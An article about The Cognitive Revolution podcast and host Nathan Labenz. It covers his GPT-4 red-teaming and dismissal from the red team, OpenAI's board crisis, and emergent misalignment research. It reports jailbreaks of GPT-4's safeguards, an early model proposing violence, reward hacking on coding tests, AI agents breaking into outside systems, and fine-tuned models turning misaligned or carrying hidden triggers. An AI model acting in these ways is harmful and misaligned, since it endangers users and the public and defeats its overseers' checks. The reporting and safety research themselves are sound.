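# The Cognitive Revolution and other AI podcasts for engineers and founders that cover both capabilities and safety

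## What are podcasts for AI builders, and where does The Cognitive Revolution fit?

A builder podcast is made mainly for AI builders, meaning the engineers, founders and product managers who make products or systems with AI. A typical episode is a long interview with someone who has a new product, company or research paper to explain. Some of these shows also cover AI safety, the research and policy aimed at preventing AI systems from causing serious harm, including harm from people losing control of them. The best-known show that covers both building and safety is The Cognitive Revolution, which the entrepreneur Nathan Labenz has hosted since February 2023.

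Latent Space, "the AI Engineer podcast", is a clear example of a podcast for builders. Its co-host Shawn Wang, known online as swyx, raised a problem that concerns its listeners when he was a guest on The Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM #4* (2026). He complained that about half of the AI-written code that passes SWE-bench, a standard programming test, is too poor for a team to accept into its product.

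A safety podcast is one presented as being about AI risk or safety. One example is Consistently Candid, where Sarah Hastings Woodhouse discusses AI safety and philosophy, mostly without technical detail.

The mixed format covers safety and capabilities (what AI systems can do) in the same feed, and often in the same episode. A podcast for builders can use this format, and The Cognitive Revolution does. Its three newest episodes in Pod Engine's podcast directory date from the last ten days of November 2026. In one, two former AI advisers to President Biden argue for using America's lead over China to work on safety. Another features guests discussing AI control and the risks of superintelligence, along with the head of a charity. In the third, the technology chief of Lovable, whose software lets people build apps, explains how the company reached $600 million in annualised revenue.

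Labenz changes his emphasis to suit his audience. In 2024 he was a guest on Consistently Candid, and he republished the conversation on The Cognitive Revolution as *The Case for Cautious AI Optimism, from the Consistently Candid podcast*. In his introduction, he says he assumes his regular listeners are already convinced of AI's benefits, so he feels he has to remind them how much nobody knows. Hastings Woodhouse's listeners were already worried, so he spent the time with them explaining why he does not think catastrophe is close to inevitable.

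### Long interviews and the boom after ChatGPT

Erik Torenberg, the investor who started The Cognitive Revolution with Labenz, made the case for long interviews in *Introducing Turpentine* when he launched his podcast network, Turpentine, in 2023. He argued that the people with the most useful knowledge of a field are busy using it and seldom write it down, so an interview may be the only way to get it. He also wanted the hosts to be practitioners. The network's name comes from a remark he credits to Picasso, that critics get together to discuss form and meaning while artists discuss where to buy cheap turpentine. A host who has built something with a language model can ask which approach failed, and an engineer can use the answer at work.

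Long episodes also leave room for the background needed to understand a technical result. Eight consecutive episodes from September and October 2025 in Apple Podcasts' *The Cognitive Revolution* listing run from one hour to two and three-quarter hours, with a median of about an hour and a half. Labenz spent two weeks reading to prepare for a December 2023 episode on Mamba, a language model design different from the one behind ChatGPT. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Evolution of the Revolution*, he guessed that the episode did as much for his audience's understanding of where AI was heading as ten interviews with startup chief executives. Neither he nor Torenberg, who was looking for hosts and sponsors when he made his argument, offered any measure of what listeners learn.

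Such shows multiplied after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 because there was suddenly much more to discuss and newcomers could catch up quickly. Labenz told Torenberg in The Cognitive Revolution's *The Upside and Downside Case for AI* that by early 2023 the large laboratories had done enough of the deep research for other companies to turn it into products. He expected most of those products to reach the public within one to two years, and he was finding something new almost every day, usually on Twitter. The transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and its rivals, dates from 2017, and Labenz told listeners that for practical purposes they had only about five years of intellectual history to learn.

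The other reason was money, because a podcast for a narrow profession can charge sponsors for the quality of its audience instead of its size. This was the commercial idea behind Turpentine. A year into his show, Labenz reported that a medium-sized audience could support an AI podcast financially if the listeners were valuable enough. Publishers are still entering this market. The technology news outlet The Information planned to start AI Deep Dive, a weekly live show on the harder technical problems in AI, on 14 September 2026, according to Axios' *The Information bets bigger on video with new AI show* (2026). The show is part of a video business that the company expects to bring in at least $10 million a year by 2027.

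### From side project to 405 episodes

Goodpods lists Suhail Doshi of the image-generation company Playground AI as The Cognitive Revolution's first guest, in February 2023. Torenberg modeled the show on Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast that explains the week's events, discusses why they matter, and stages debates. The show's name reflects Labenz's view that AI is best compared to the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Coal-powered machines took over work that people had done with muscle, and he expected AI to take over cognitive work in the same way.

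The two hosts wanted guests who were, in Labenz's words, "already living in the future", people building with the newest tools and with ambitious plans for one corner of life. They told Business Insider, in remarks reprinted on the show's site, that they preferred people who were shaping the moment to people "analyzing from the sidelines". The show also covered risk from the beginning, though that preference would seem to favour founders over critics. The second episode has chapters on the dangers of AI and on starting an AI company. Its notes include a thank-you to the sponsor, a company that generates online advertisements with AI, and a link to a paper on AI risk by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn that AI could destroy humanity.

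When Torenberg announced Turpentine a few months later, The Cognitive Revolution was one of its first three shows, along with Moment of Zen and Upstream. He called the network "decisively pro-tech". Turpentine offered to do everything else if hosts put in a couple of hours a week. Labenz, who had started the podcast as a fun way to share what he was learning, made about 100 episodes in the first year and said he could not have come close to that without Turpentine's staff.

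In March 2024 he set up his own feed. He wanted room to experiment with formats and to be sure he could always use his influence in the public interest. He said nobody had pressured him so far, but he expected AI to become more politically contentious. The old feed was to become Turpentine AI, a platform for other hosts as well.

That separation seems to have been less complete than he planned. Labenz was still introducing Torenberg as his co-host in mid-2024. The feed that Pod Engine follows goes back to 3 February 2023, and its description still lists Torenberg as a host and Turpentine, which he has since sold, as the network. By 2025, the episode descriptions usually described Labenz interviewing alone, and a company called aipodcast.ing was producing the show.

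On 1 December 2026 the feed held 405 episodes, or about two a week since the show began. Not all of them are original interviews, because the feed includes crossover episodes from other podcasts and, starting this year, highlights from a second programme.

### AI in the AM

The second programme grew out of an experiment with shorter conversations. On 17 December 2025 Labenz and Prakash Narayanan broadcast a live review of the year, The Cognitive Revolution's *AI 2025 → 2026 Live Show*. Narayanan trained as an electrical engineer at Stanford, then worked in investment banking and distressed debt in Asia before turning to AI. Labenz joked during the show that people had described his usual interview as a "forced march" through a guest's worldview. The live show would give nine guests about 20 minutes each. Narayanan's reason for the change was that a long podcast tends to come at the end of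 a body of work, and many of the people they wanted to hear from were in the middle of theirs.

A second live show followed in February 2026, and the third, in April, was named AI in the AM. Labenz introduced its guests in The Cognitive Revolution's *Welcome to AI in the AM*. They were the head of a company that trains AI to design circuit boards, a Stanford political economist working on public oversight of AI companies, and the founders of a San Francisco shop managed by an AI agent that also hires the human staff. By June the pair were on air most weekday mornings, for two to three hours at a time, with a separate feed for the full recordings. They relaunched the programme in August with nine guests over four mornings, then edited those shows into a single highlights episode for The Cognitive Revolution's feed.

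On its website, AI:AM describes Narayanan as leaning towards deployment and the economic upside, and Labenz as leaning towards research, safety and the risks of rapid gains in capability. The same page carries the promise "Builders first". The mixed format therefore comes partly from the choice of hosts, who are free to disagree on air. In the August relaunch, Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, accused OpenAI of negligence over AI agents that had broken into outside systems. Narayanan replied that startups always run on duct tape and that large companies routinely leave known security holes open. Labenz partly agreed but still thought standards had to rise.

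In the second episode of The Cognitive Revolution, in 2023, Torenberg wondered when AI would replace him and Labenz as hosts and whether the audience would notice. Labenz answered by describing a new service that cloned a voice for $22 a month. In the show's *AI in the AM — Weekly Highlights* (2026), a clone of Labenz's voice reads the narration between the clips, and the show notes disclose this.

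### Labenz and the idea of scouting

Labenz studied philosophy and became interested in AI risk long before he worked with AI. Around 2007 he was reading Yudkowsky's essays, which he found compelling but highly speculative. He saw the danger as similar to an asteroid strike, unlikely but worth having somebody watch for in any civilisation with a division of labour. He didn't think he was strong enough in mathematics to do that work himself, so he supported the people who were and went on with his business.

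The business was Waymark, a company he founded to let small firms make their own video ads in a web browser. Customers told him that the tool was easy to use but that they didn't know what to say. OpenAI's GPT-3 could write a first script for them. Labenz dates his "eureka moment" to late 2021, when a version of GPT-3 that Waymark had fine-tuned for its task first succeeded. He cancelled board meetings and put the company's other work aside for about six months while the staff learned the technology. Running the company then interfered with the AI work, so he made his chief operating officer, an old friend, chief executive and continued his research. Early access to GPT-4 as one of OpenAI's outside testers persuaded him to look well beyond Waymark.

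He calls his current work AI scouting, by which he means trying to understand AI developments at every level, from chips and training data to markets and social effects. He does this by talking to everyone from academics to heavy users and by building and testing things himself. His goal was to have no major blind spots. In some episodes, called "scouting reports," he presents the results without a guest. By 2024 he was describing the project as both inspired and "fundamentally flawed." He thought somebody should survey the whole field, but AI was spreading into all of society, which is too much for anyone to track.

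In keeping with his role as a scout, Labenz said in 2024 that he would focus on the current state of AI before turning to what should be done about it, because people were too confused about existing systems to make good policy decisions. He added that the smartest people he knew were radically uncertain about where AI would end up, and that if he sounded "a bit both-sidesy", his ambivalence was sincere.

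Labenz gave the fullest defence of this order in January 2024, in an interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice and runs a podcast. He argued that much of what people took to be the future already existed, and that an accurate picture of the present would give them more respect for what might follow, and a little fear. He also listed thresholds that somebody should notice as soon as AI crossed them: deceiving its user, making discoveries that humans had not made, developing consistent goals of its own, and carrying out large tasks alone. General-purpose systems had made no real discoveries at that point, but in June 2026 he and Narayanan discussed one on air. An OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture about distances between points that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946.

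Wiblin argued that it would be a serious mistake to examine GPT-4, find it capable of only minor harm and stop worrying, because where AI is heading matters more than what it can do now. Labenz agreed that forecasting was worth doing and said he meant his work to inform it. That is a reasonable answer, but it depends on listeners extrapolating for themselves, and a founder who tuned in for product ideas may not do so.

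He never meant to stay out of policy for good, and by 2026 he no longer did. In the newsletter for the April show, he called a one-in-twenty chance of human extinction "absolutely worth freaking out about" and suggested that opponents of AI mobilise voters for regulation and international treaties. In August he proposed limiting how much more computing power a laboratory may use to train its next internal model than it used for its best released model. He also proposed capping the number of actions AI agents can take per minute.

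A product interview may bring those arguments to engineers and founders who would never choose a safety podcast, or the show's audience may consist largely of people who, like Labenz, have been reading about AI risk for years. BuySellAds' *The Cognitive Revolution Podcast* gives sponsors a figure of more than 500,000 downloads a month, but that can't settle which is true, since a download is one request for an audio file and one listener can make many. The first question about the mixed format is therefore whom it reaches. The second is how the hosts' other interests affect it, since the interviewer has founded an AI company and reads out advertisements for Claude, the AI model of one of the laboratories he covers.

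## What happened when Labenz tested GPT-4 and went to OpenAI's board?

Labenz first saw GPT-4 because his company was a paying customer of OpenAI. He then joined the model's red team, a group of outsiders whom OpenAI asked to look for dangerous or faulty behaviour before release. OpenAI removed him from the team after he took his worries to friends and a member of OpenAI's board, and he kept this private for a year. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Five days later Labenz told his story on The Cognitive Revolution. He also published a written version, *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, in which he answered "I don't think so".

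### Two months with an unreleased model

Early in 2022 Waymark joined an OpenAI programme that cost a couple of thousand dollars a month and included an account manager and technical help. Labenz recalled in The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Discussion with Red Teamer Nathan Labenz and Erik Torenberg* that his team soon had more feedback for OpenAI than questions. OpenAI had few prominent customers at the time, so a small firm with useful comments could get early access to a new model. The email offering that access came in late August, at midnight where Labenz lived, and he stayed up for hours testing the model.

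Many of his tests re-enacted appointments he had paid for, with the model playing the doctor, lawyer or mechanic. He chose cases where he already knew the outcome, because a model can make up things that a layman can't check. In one, he described a white lump that an eccentric dentist had once stuck to the back of his tooth. The model replied that this didn't sound like standard practice and mentioned that dentists often harden such material with ultraviolet light. Labenz then remembered his dentist doing this. The model also recommended roughly what a second dentist had done. After dozens of these sessions, he called the model "human-level" but not "human-like".

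OpenAI's staff seemed less sure of the model's value. In a customer interview, they asked Labenz whether it might be useful in knowledge work, and he told them he already preferred it to seeing a doctor. They answered that earlier models had also impressed them but then failed to catch on. He asked whether there was a safety review he could join, and they invited him to the red team.

Labenz thought the project was poor. By his count it had about 30 participants, half of them active, and most had little skill at writing prompts. In 2022 a badly worded prompt could keep a model from reasoning step by step, so testers often underestimated GPT-4, and one reported no improvement over GPT-3. OpenAI gave the testers little guidance. Labenz worked 80 hours a week without pay and for a while wrote about half the posts in the group's channel.

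Other testers' accounts suggest that Labenz saw only part of the effort. The Financial Times put the group at 50 academics and experts, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET researcher Heather Frase tested whether GPT-4 could help criminals. Paul Röttger, who works on detecting toxic content, told Sifted that he reported harmful answers, OpenAI dealt with them and he tried again. Testers also found problems that Labenz, a video entrepreneur in the American Midwest, was unlikely to notice. One tester told the Financial Times (2023) that the model invented more names, numbers and events in Farsi than in English. Labenz was not alone in wanting more. The Harvard researcher Aviv Ovadya said in Marketplace's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, "red team" member says* that this kind of testing had to go further.

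Labenz's main concern was whether OpenAI could control the model. OpenAI had trained the first version he saw with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes it towards answers that score well. If the ratings reward only satisfying the user, the model isn't taught to refuse criminal requests, and the early model did help with them. When Labenz played an extremist who wanted to stop AI, it eventually proposed violence against named people.

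Late in the project, OpenAI gave testers a "safety" version and told them to expect it to refuse requests in all the unsafe categories. It refused when Labenz asked plainly for help with mass killing, but it answered after he made a minor change to the prompt, of a kind any experienced user would know. Every similar trick he tried also worked. OpenAI's staff said they couldn't reproduce the problem and asked whether he was using the right model, so he sent them screenshots.

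### The board member

Labenz told OpenAI that he supported releasing GPT-4. He thought that even the uncontrolled version was too weak to cause a catastrophe and that its benefits would far outweigh the harm. He worried about the next model, because capabilities were improving much faster than the means of controlling them. He asked whether OpenAI had set conditions for release and what it would do if it couldn't control a stronger system. The staff said they had a plan but could not discuss it. He warned them that he might have to tell somebody more senior, and they neither agreed nor told him not to.

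He then consulted a few friends in AI safety research. They had heard rumours about GPT-4, but nobody had given them a credible summary of what it could do. They advised him to stay within the chain of command and speak to a board member of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI, because the board included people who cared about long-term safety.

The board member he reached had seen a demonstration and heard that the model was good but had never used it. Labenz, who had been testing it for two months, was astonished. He remembers the board member being confident of getting access on request, though he admits he has replayed the conversation so often that his memory of it may be distorted. Labenz urged the board member to try the model and to look into the gap between its power and OpenAI's control of it, and the board member promised to investigate.

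Soon afterwards the red team's organisers called Labenz to a video meeting and removed him from the team. Another tester had told them that Labenz was talking to people outside the company. Labenz believes this person feared that news of such a powerful model would speed up the race to build more. The board member then wrote that OpenAI's team had reported Labenz "guilty of indiscretions" and that the matter would continue internally without him.

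Labenz has since summarised this as going to the board and getting kicked out. OpenAI told him at the time that it was removing him for talking to outsiders, and companies ordinarily want to keep unreleased products secret. He replied that he had consulted only a few trusted people, after OpenAI refused to tell him anything that might have reassured him, and that he had not gone to the press or posted online. This is his own account, and he left everyone else in it anonymous, which makes it hard to get the other side.

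### Why he waited a year

Labenz considered going to a major news outlet or a member of Congress but decided to wait, reasoning that he could always speak later. A few weeks later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which used the weaker GPT-3.5. He ran his old red-team prompts and found the safeguards far better than those he had seen during the project, though users were still getting round them on the first day. He took this as a sign that OpenAI was trying out its controls on a less capable model first, and he wrote to tell its staff so. He also warned them that showing testers alarming behaviour without explanation could radicalise some of the testers. The staff told him they had learned from the project and would do some things differently.

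Two weeks after GPT-4's release in March 2023, Labenz described the testing on The Cognitive Revolution, called the early model "totally amoral" and urged extreme caution about building larger ones. He held back his conversation with the board member, his removal, and a specific flaw that OpenAI had not fixed.

GPT-4 would play a con artist trying to trick someone into giving up private information, even when the prompt explicitly said this was a crime. Labenz reported this flaw during the red-team project, then tried the same prompt on each new version and wrote to OpenAI again whenever it worked. It kept working until November 2023, when OpenAI released a version that refused his original wording but accepted a milder one.

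Labenz gave different reasons for keeping the board story and the flaw quiet. He thought the board story would have come across as an attack on OpenAI however carefully he told it, and he saw no useful time to tell it before Altman's dismissal. He kept quiet about the flaw because he did not want to advertise a method to criminals and was afraid of damaging his relationship with OpenAI. OpenAI's website featured Waymark as a customer, which his team was proud of. In the episode, which 80,000 Hours later replayed, he said he had already experienced "a little bit of tit for tat" and did not want more. He spoke once people everywhere were trying to understand OpenAI and he trusted that the relationship would survive.

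The case helps show what a builder can contribute as a witness. Labenz had better evidence than the safety researchers he consulted and the board member he tried to warn, because he bought OpenAI's product and knew how to use it. That business relationship also gave him a reason not to publish, though by his own account it was one of several, and it applied most clearly to the flaw. The result was still a delay for the public, which learned only after GPT-4 had been on sale for eight months that OpenAI had dropped one of its most active testers, and that a model used by millions would still act out a fraud he had reported a year before.

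### Praise for OpenAI, and its limits

By then Labenz thought much better of the company. In the essay he wrote that after a slow start it had "struck an impressive balance" between spreading its technology and investing in long-term safety. He cited Altman's public acknowledgement that AI could end in disaster for everyone, Microsoft researchers' detailed studies of GPT-4, and a commitment to independent audits. He was especially impressed that OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power to a new Superalignment team, formed to work out how to control AI smarter than people. In August 2023 he told Wiblin that he could hardly imagine a better set of companies leading the field.

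Labenz stood by his criticism, telling Wiblin that OpenAI's single-minded pursuit of AI more capable than people at almost everything was "misguided" when nobody had a clear way to control such AI. He called himself an "adoption accelerationist and a hyperscaling pauser", meaning he wanted people to use existing models widely while companies held off on training much larger ones.

Labenz's praise relied partly on OpenAI's commitment to its Superalignment team, which he counted as a reason for trust before anybody could check whether OpenAI would keep it. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, left OpenAI and complained that management had not given it the resources it had promised. Hetzner (2024) reported in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* that OpenAI then disbanded the team.

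### What he knew about Altman's dismissal

Labenz saw firsthand only that a board member knew very little about OpenAI's most important product in the autumn of 2022. Everything he said about the events of November 2023 was inference, and he said he had no inside information. He guessed that his complaint had at most "planted a seed".

Labenz mainly inferred that Altman had failed to make the board understand how important GPT-4 was, and that the directors gradually lost confidence in him over a series of such episodes. The first inference doesn't necessarily follow from what Labenz saw, because a board member can also neglect to try a product. Labenz himself wrote, "I blame everyone here". He was more speculative about the timing. When he spoke to Wiblin on 27 November, he thought the most likely trigger was a recent technical advance that had alarmed Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist,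 whose vote gave the board its majority.

Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, has since supported the first idea and disputed the second. After stepping down in late 2023, she wrote that the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company and that the directors did not want to slow its work, according to Fortune (2023). Hetzner reported that she said on The TED AI Show in May 2024 that Altman had withheld information for years and sometimes lied outright, and that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch on Twitter. ChatGPT launched only weeks after Labenz spoke with the board member, so Toner's account gives a second example of directors knowing too little about OpenAI's products at that time.

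Toner also accused Altman of giving the board inaccurate information about safety processes, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter*. This is close to what Labenz had feared, but her account of the final weeks is quite different from his. She denied that a technical advance had frightened the directors. She said they were already seriously discussing whether to dismiss Altman in October 2023, when he began lying to other directors to force her out over a paper she had co-written, which compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with that of its rival Anthropic.

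Bret Taylor, who became OpenAI's chairman after the crisis, responded for the company. He said he was disappointed that Toner kept returning to the subject. According to Taylor, a review by the law firm WilmerHale had found that the board did not act out of concern about product safety or security. Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* noted that he did not address her specific claims. His statement counts against Labenz's belief that large questions of AI safety were the directors' main motive, and it fits the simpler explanation that they no longer believed what Altman told them.

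### The rebroadcast on 80,000 Hours

Wiblin had listened to Labenz's episode as soon as it came out and thought a retelling would be no better. He played about an hour of that episode in the middle of his own interview, then questioned Labenz about it. He warned listeners not to stop halfway, because the part critical of OpenAI came first and they would miss how far Labenz's opinion had changed.

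By December, when the episode appeared, nearly everyone involved in the dispute was denying that it had been about a specific disagreement over safety. Wiblin told listeners that this was in some tension with Labenz's explanation, a caution the original lacked. He thought the directors might still have doubted whether OpenAI's leaders were treating the technology seriously enough. He disclosed that he had once interviewed Toner and that another former director, Tasha McCauley, sat on the board of 80,000 Hours' parent organisation, but said neither connection had given him inside knowledge.

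Labenz then released the whole interview in The Cognitive Revolution's feed as *Nathan on The 80,000 Hours Podcast*, with an introduction recommending Wiblin's show. The interview, made for an audience interested in the world's most pressing problems, included corrections to the account he had first given on his podcast for builders. Listeners who had heard only the first version could now learn that the people involved disputed part of it.

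### Outside testers still have no guarantees

The essay ended with proposals prompted directly by Labenz's removal. He wanted the government to stop companies from cutting off red teams for reporting concerns, and to protect AI whistleblowers. He also suggested requiring companies that train the largest models to let the public test them during training.

He returned to the subject in August 2026, in The Cognitive Revolution's *AI in the AM*. OpenAI's agents had broken into outside systems that summer, and the company had asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. Labenz said that people at the few organisations that get this kind of access had repeatedly told him in private that their first concern was to be "invited back next time". They had no contractual or other right to access, and a company that dropped a tester did not have to replace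 it. He thought they had handled this well so far, but he wanted guarantees that the public would hear what they really thought. He did not name the people who told him this, so listeners could not tell whether any particular report had been softened.

His guest Adam Gleave, who runs the safety research organisation FAR.AI, agreed that the companies held most of the power. FAR.AI refuses to sign any contract that would stop it from commenting on a model the public can use, and Gleave said it therefore lacks access to some developers' models. He proposed standard terms for how many weeks testers get and what confidentiality a company may ask for at each level of access. A developer could still decline to work with any outside tester, so he also wanted an industry regulator modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers and can in effect put a firm out of business. Most of the new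 regulator's board would come from outside the industry.

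## How does The Cognitive Revolution combine product news with safety?

Labenz brings safety to an audience of builders in three ways. He alternates safety episodes, such as policy interviews, with product episodes, covers both subjects within a single episode, and uses findings from safety research to answer practical questions about building. Listeners who want only product news can easily skip an episode, or a chapter with a little more effort, but will find it much harder to skip a safety finding that is part of the answer to an engineering question.

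### Alternating episodes

The three late-November episodes in Pod Engine's directory show how quickly the subject can change. On 21 November, the guests were Ben Buchanan and Tantum Collins, the former Biden advisers who argued for using a lead over China to work on safety. An AI in the AM compilation followed on the 26th. On the 28th, Lovable's technology chief, Fabian Hedin, described helping large customers adjust now that employees outside engineering can build software.

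A founder who subscribes for interviews like Hedin's therefore also receives the one with Buchanan and Collins without looking for it. But its title begins "Spend the Lead on Safety", so a founder who isn't interested in safety can easily skip it.

Nine consecutive episodes from about mid-February to mid-March 2026 give a rough idea of the balance. Sorted by the main subject in The Cognitive Revolution's own descriptions, they come out like this:

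| Main subject | Episodes | Share | Guests or topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety or policy | 3 | 33% | Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute; Jassi Pannu on engineered pandemics; a live show with Helen Toner, Jeremie Harris and a biology writer |
| Product or company | 2 | 22% | OpenAI's head of health AI; the founders of Harmonic, which makes AI for mathematical proofs |
| Technical research | 2 | 22% | Goodfire on the inner workings of models; a MiniMax researcher on training |
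| Other | 2 | 22% | A parent's team of AI agents for homeschooling; Labenz's survey of AI for lawyers |

Several of these episodes could go in other categories. Goodfire is a company, and the guests from it discussed both a way to reduce false statements by models and what their research means for controlling powerful models. The MiniMax episode covers the company's models as much as training methods. OpenAI's head of health AI talked about safeguards as well as the product. Labenz's survey for lawyers covered deception by AI models along with their uses in medicine and law. One of the three live-show guests talked about cancer treatment.

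Safety's share could be anywhere from 22% (two episodes, if the live show is excluded) to 56% (five episodes, if Goodfire and the survey are added). With so few episodes, the count supports only a loose conclusion that safety is a regular main subject rather than an occasional special.

### Joining subjects in one episode

Sorting episodes by main subject misses much of the safety material. For eight of the nine episodes, the description or chapter list mentions safety, alignment (getting an AI system to act on the goals people intend) or a closely related problem. The homeschooling episode is the exception, though its guest did discuss guardrails for her agents.

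In the product interviews, the safety discussions are fairly short and often come late. The Harmonic interview has a chapter on "2030 vision and safety" in its last eight minutes. OpenAI's head of health AI spent about 13 minutes on oversight and alignment, starting more than an hour and a half into the conversation. The MiniMax episode covers alignment and safety for five and a half minutes near the middle. A listener who stops after an hour would miss two of the three discussions.

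AI:AM #4, a compilation from the week of 22 June 2026, puts the subjects in the opposite order. It opens with about 45 minutes on whether models might be conscious and whether people will lose control of civilisation. A short conversation about Europe's position in AI comes next, followed by almost an hour on engineering and business, according to The Cognitive Revolution's chapter list.

The opening guest, Cameron Berg, runs Reciprocal Research, which looks for evidence of consciousness in AI. He has leading models read short descriptions of how different systems work and score each one against the main theories of consciousness. The scores imply about a 30% probability that a leading language model is conscious, and 46% for a bee. The figure rises to 40–45% for the same language model working inside a coding agent, because some theories give weight to acting in the world. Berg also found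 that the models gave higher scores when he told them they were evaluating a system identical to themselves, which is a good reason not to treat the percentages as measurements.

David Duvenaud, a machine-learning professor at the University of Toronto, followed with his theory of "gradual disempowerment". He thinks people could lose control even if every AI system does what its users want. They would hand over one decision after another, each time for a sensible reason, until the economy no longer needed them as workers or customers. Duvenaud expects people to prefer a reliable machine for anything important, since a human might have a stroke. He puts the probability of disaster at around 80%. The stable world he described would require a ban on startups, among other things.

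Later guests returned to the problems of running a company. Eric Olson of Consensus, a search engine for scientific papers, explained how to get about 95% of the best models' performance from much smaller ones. His company uses around 20 very fast classifiers to sort questions by field and difficulty, then sends each question to a suitable model. Eric Vaughan, whose company IgniteTech buys software businesses and rebuilds them around AI, said that anyone who didn't think they were behind was "doomed".

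Duvenaud and Vaughan gave separate interviews, so neither had to answer the other. Labenz connects them in his narration by inviting listeners to start inside the model and "zoom out". The episode connects its subjects more closely where engineers and safety researchers already share a problem. Shawn Wang of Latent Space described models that cheat on coding tests, for example by changing files they shouldn't touch. Safety researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the intended task. Wang was interested in writing code that a team can maintain, and he recommended private tests that models haven't seen during training, which engineers can use whether or not they agree with Duvenaud.

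### "Is fine-tuning dead?"

On 22 January 2026, Labenz released *AMA Part 2*, a solo episode of The Cognitive Revolution answering listeners' questions. The first question was "Is fine-tuning dead?" Fine-tuning means further training an already trained model on a much smaller set of examples, usually to make it better at one task. Waymark needed fine-tuning in 2021 because GPT-3 could not reliably learn the structure of a video script from the few examples that fit in a prompt.

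Labenz thought fine-tuning was in decline. He advised most people to see how far they could get with better prompts, more detailed instructions and more examples. Relying on prompts makes it easier to switch to a new model, and companies don't let customers fine-tune their best models. He also gave a safety reason, describing an experiment by Jan Betley, Owain Evans and their colleagues in which he had played what he called a very small part.

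Betley and Evans work at Truthful AI, a nonprofit that was studying how much models can report about their own behaviour. The researchers collected 6,000 examples of a simple programming request followed by code with an unlabelled security flaw. After fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on these examples, they asked the model to rate the security of its code, and it answered 15 out of 100. It rated its own alignment at 40, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025).

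Betley mentioned this to his wife, the computer scientist Anna Sztyber-Betley, who suggested asking the model for a napalm recipe. The model refused. The researchers then asked it harmless questions unrelated to code, and some of its answers proposed that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazis or recommended poisoning a husband. The team used the name "emergent misalignment" for this effect, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects.

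GPT-4o trained on the insecure code gave clearly misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight selected questions, and 5.9% of the time on a larger set of 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. Unmodified GPT-4o almost never gave such answers. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) treats the gap between the two rates as a sign of selection effects. The lower figure is therefore safer to quote, though one misaligned answer in 17 would still be far too many for a product. Labenz told his listeners that the model "becomes generally evil" and gave no rate, so they could easily have thought the misalignment was more consistent than the researchers found.

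The control conditions help show what caused the change. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk given two months after the paper first came out, Evans (2025) explained that the team also trained a model on secure code and saw no misalignment. In another version, the user asked for insecure code and gave a reason, which *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes as an educational framing. That model also learned to write flawed code but showed basically no misalignment elsewhere. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to produce the effect. It also mattered whether users had asked for the insecure code or the model was inserting it without telling them.

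The team also compared the insecure-code model with a jailbroken one trained to accept harmful requests. The insecure-code model still refused most such requests, as it had with the napalm recipe. A developer who tests a fine-tuned model only for refusals could therefore conclude that it is fine.

Labenz explained that training can produce bad code with fewer adjustments by changing the character the model presents than by changing everything it has learned about programming. A malicious character will write insecure code and also give malicious answers to other questions. Evans similarly explained that each training step makes the assistant slightly more malicious, because a malicious assistant is more likely to write such code. In principle the model could learn to be malicious only when writing code, but none of the examples push it to stay good elsewhere.

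Researchers at OpenAI found some support for this account. Their work suggests that a model picks up many personas in its original training and that fine-tuning on bad code or bad advice can strengthen a "misaligned" one. They also found that more fine-tuning could reverse the damage.

Labenz presented the explanation as more settled than it is. He said research at OpenAI and Google DeepMind basically matched the team's first intuition. Ten months later, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still described the cause as an open question, because researchers had tested rival explanations on different models and data and could not compare them directly. The same paper cites evidence that the type of misalignment depends on the training. Insecure code tends to produce models that seek control and violate privacy, while wrong advice produces models that recommend harmful things. One of Labenz's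 labels, "evil mode", does not distinguish between these types.

Other researchers have reproduced the finding across model families and sizes. Labenz told listeners that *Nature* had published a slightly updated version of the paper that month, and he called it one of the very first AI safety papers to appear in the journal.

His advice to developers depended on how much control they have over how a model is used. He thought they probably need not worry much about strange behaviour on other tasks if the model will see only the kind of task it trained on and they control its inputs and outputs. If the public can type anything, he thought developers should be very careful and at least filter both inputs and outputs. He preferred keeping fine-tuned models in narrow, controlled settings. He also mentioned giving the model an innocent reason for the behaviour in its training examples, as in the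 educational version of the experiment. Anthropic calls this inoculation and has used it against reward hacking.

Evans's team found that misalignment was stronger when a question resembled the training examples in format, so a developer should test unrelated questions in that format as well as in ordinary conversation. The team also trained a model to write insecure code only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. The misalignment then appeared only with the trigger, so developers might never find it through ordinary testing. The newer GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers more often than GPT-4o, and Qureshi reported in a summary of a later 80,000 Hours interview with Evans that stronger models are more vulnerable.

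Most companies don't train models on deliberately insecure code, so the risk seems most relevant where a company's records contain mistakes. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) tested training on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. All the sets of wrong advice caused more misalignment than insecure code did, and subtly wrong answers were slightly worse than obviously wrong ones. Subtle errors are also the ones a company is least likely to notice. But the researchers generated these sets to be wrong, whereas real records usually mix good answers with bad, so the experiments don't show how large a particular company's risk is.

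*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* notes that even training on secure code causes some loss of alignment, and it cites another team's finding that harmless fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.51% in one class of models. This damage is more ordinary than emergent misalignment, but Labenz's general warning that developers don't really know how a narrow dataset will change a model applies to both.

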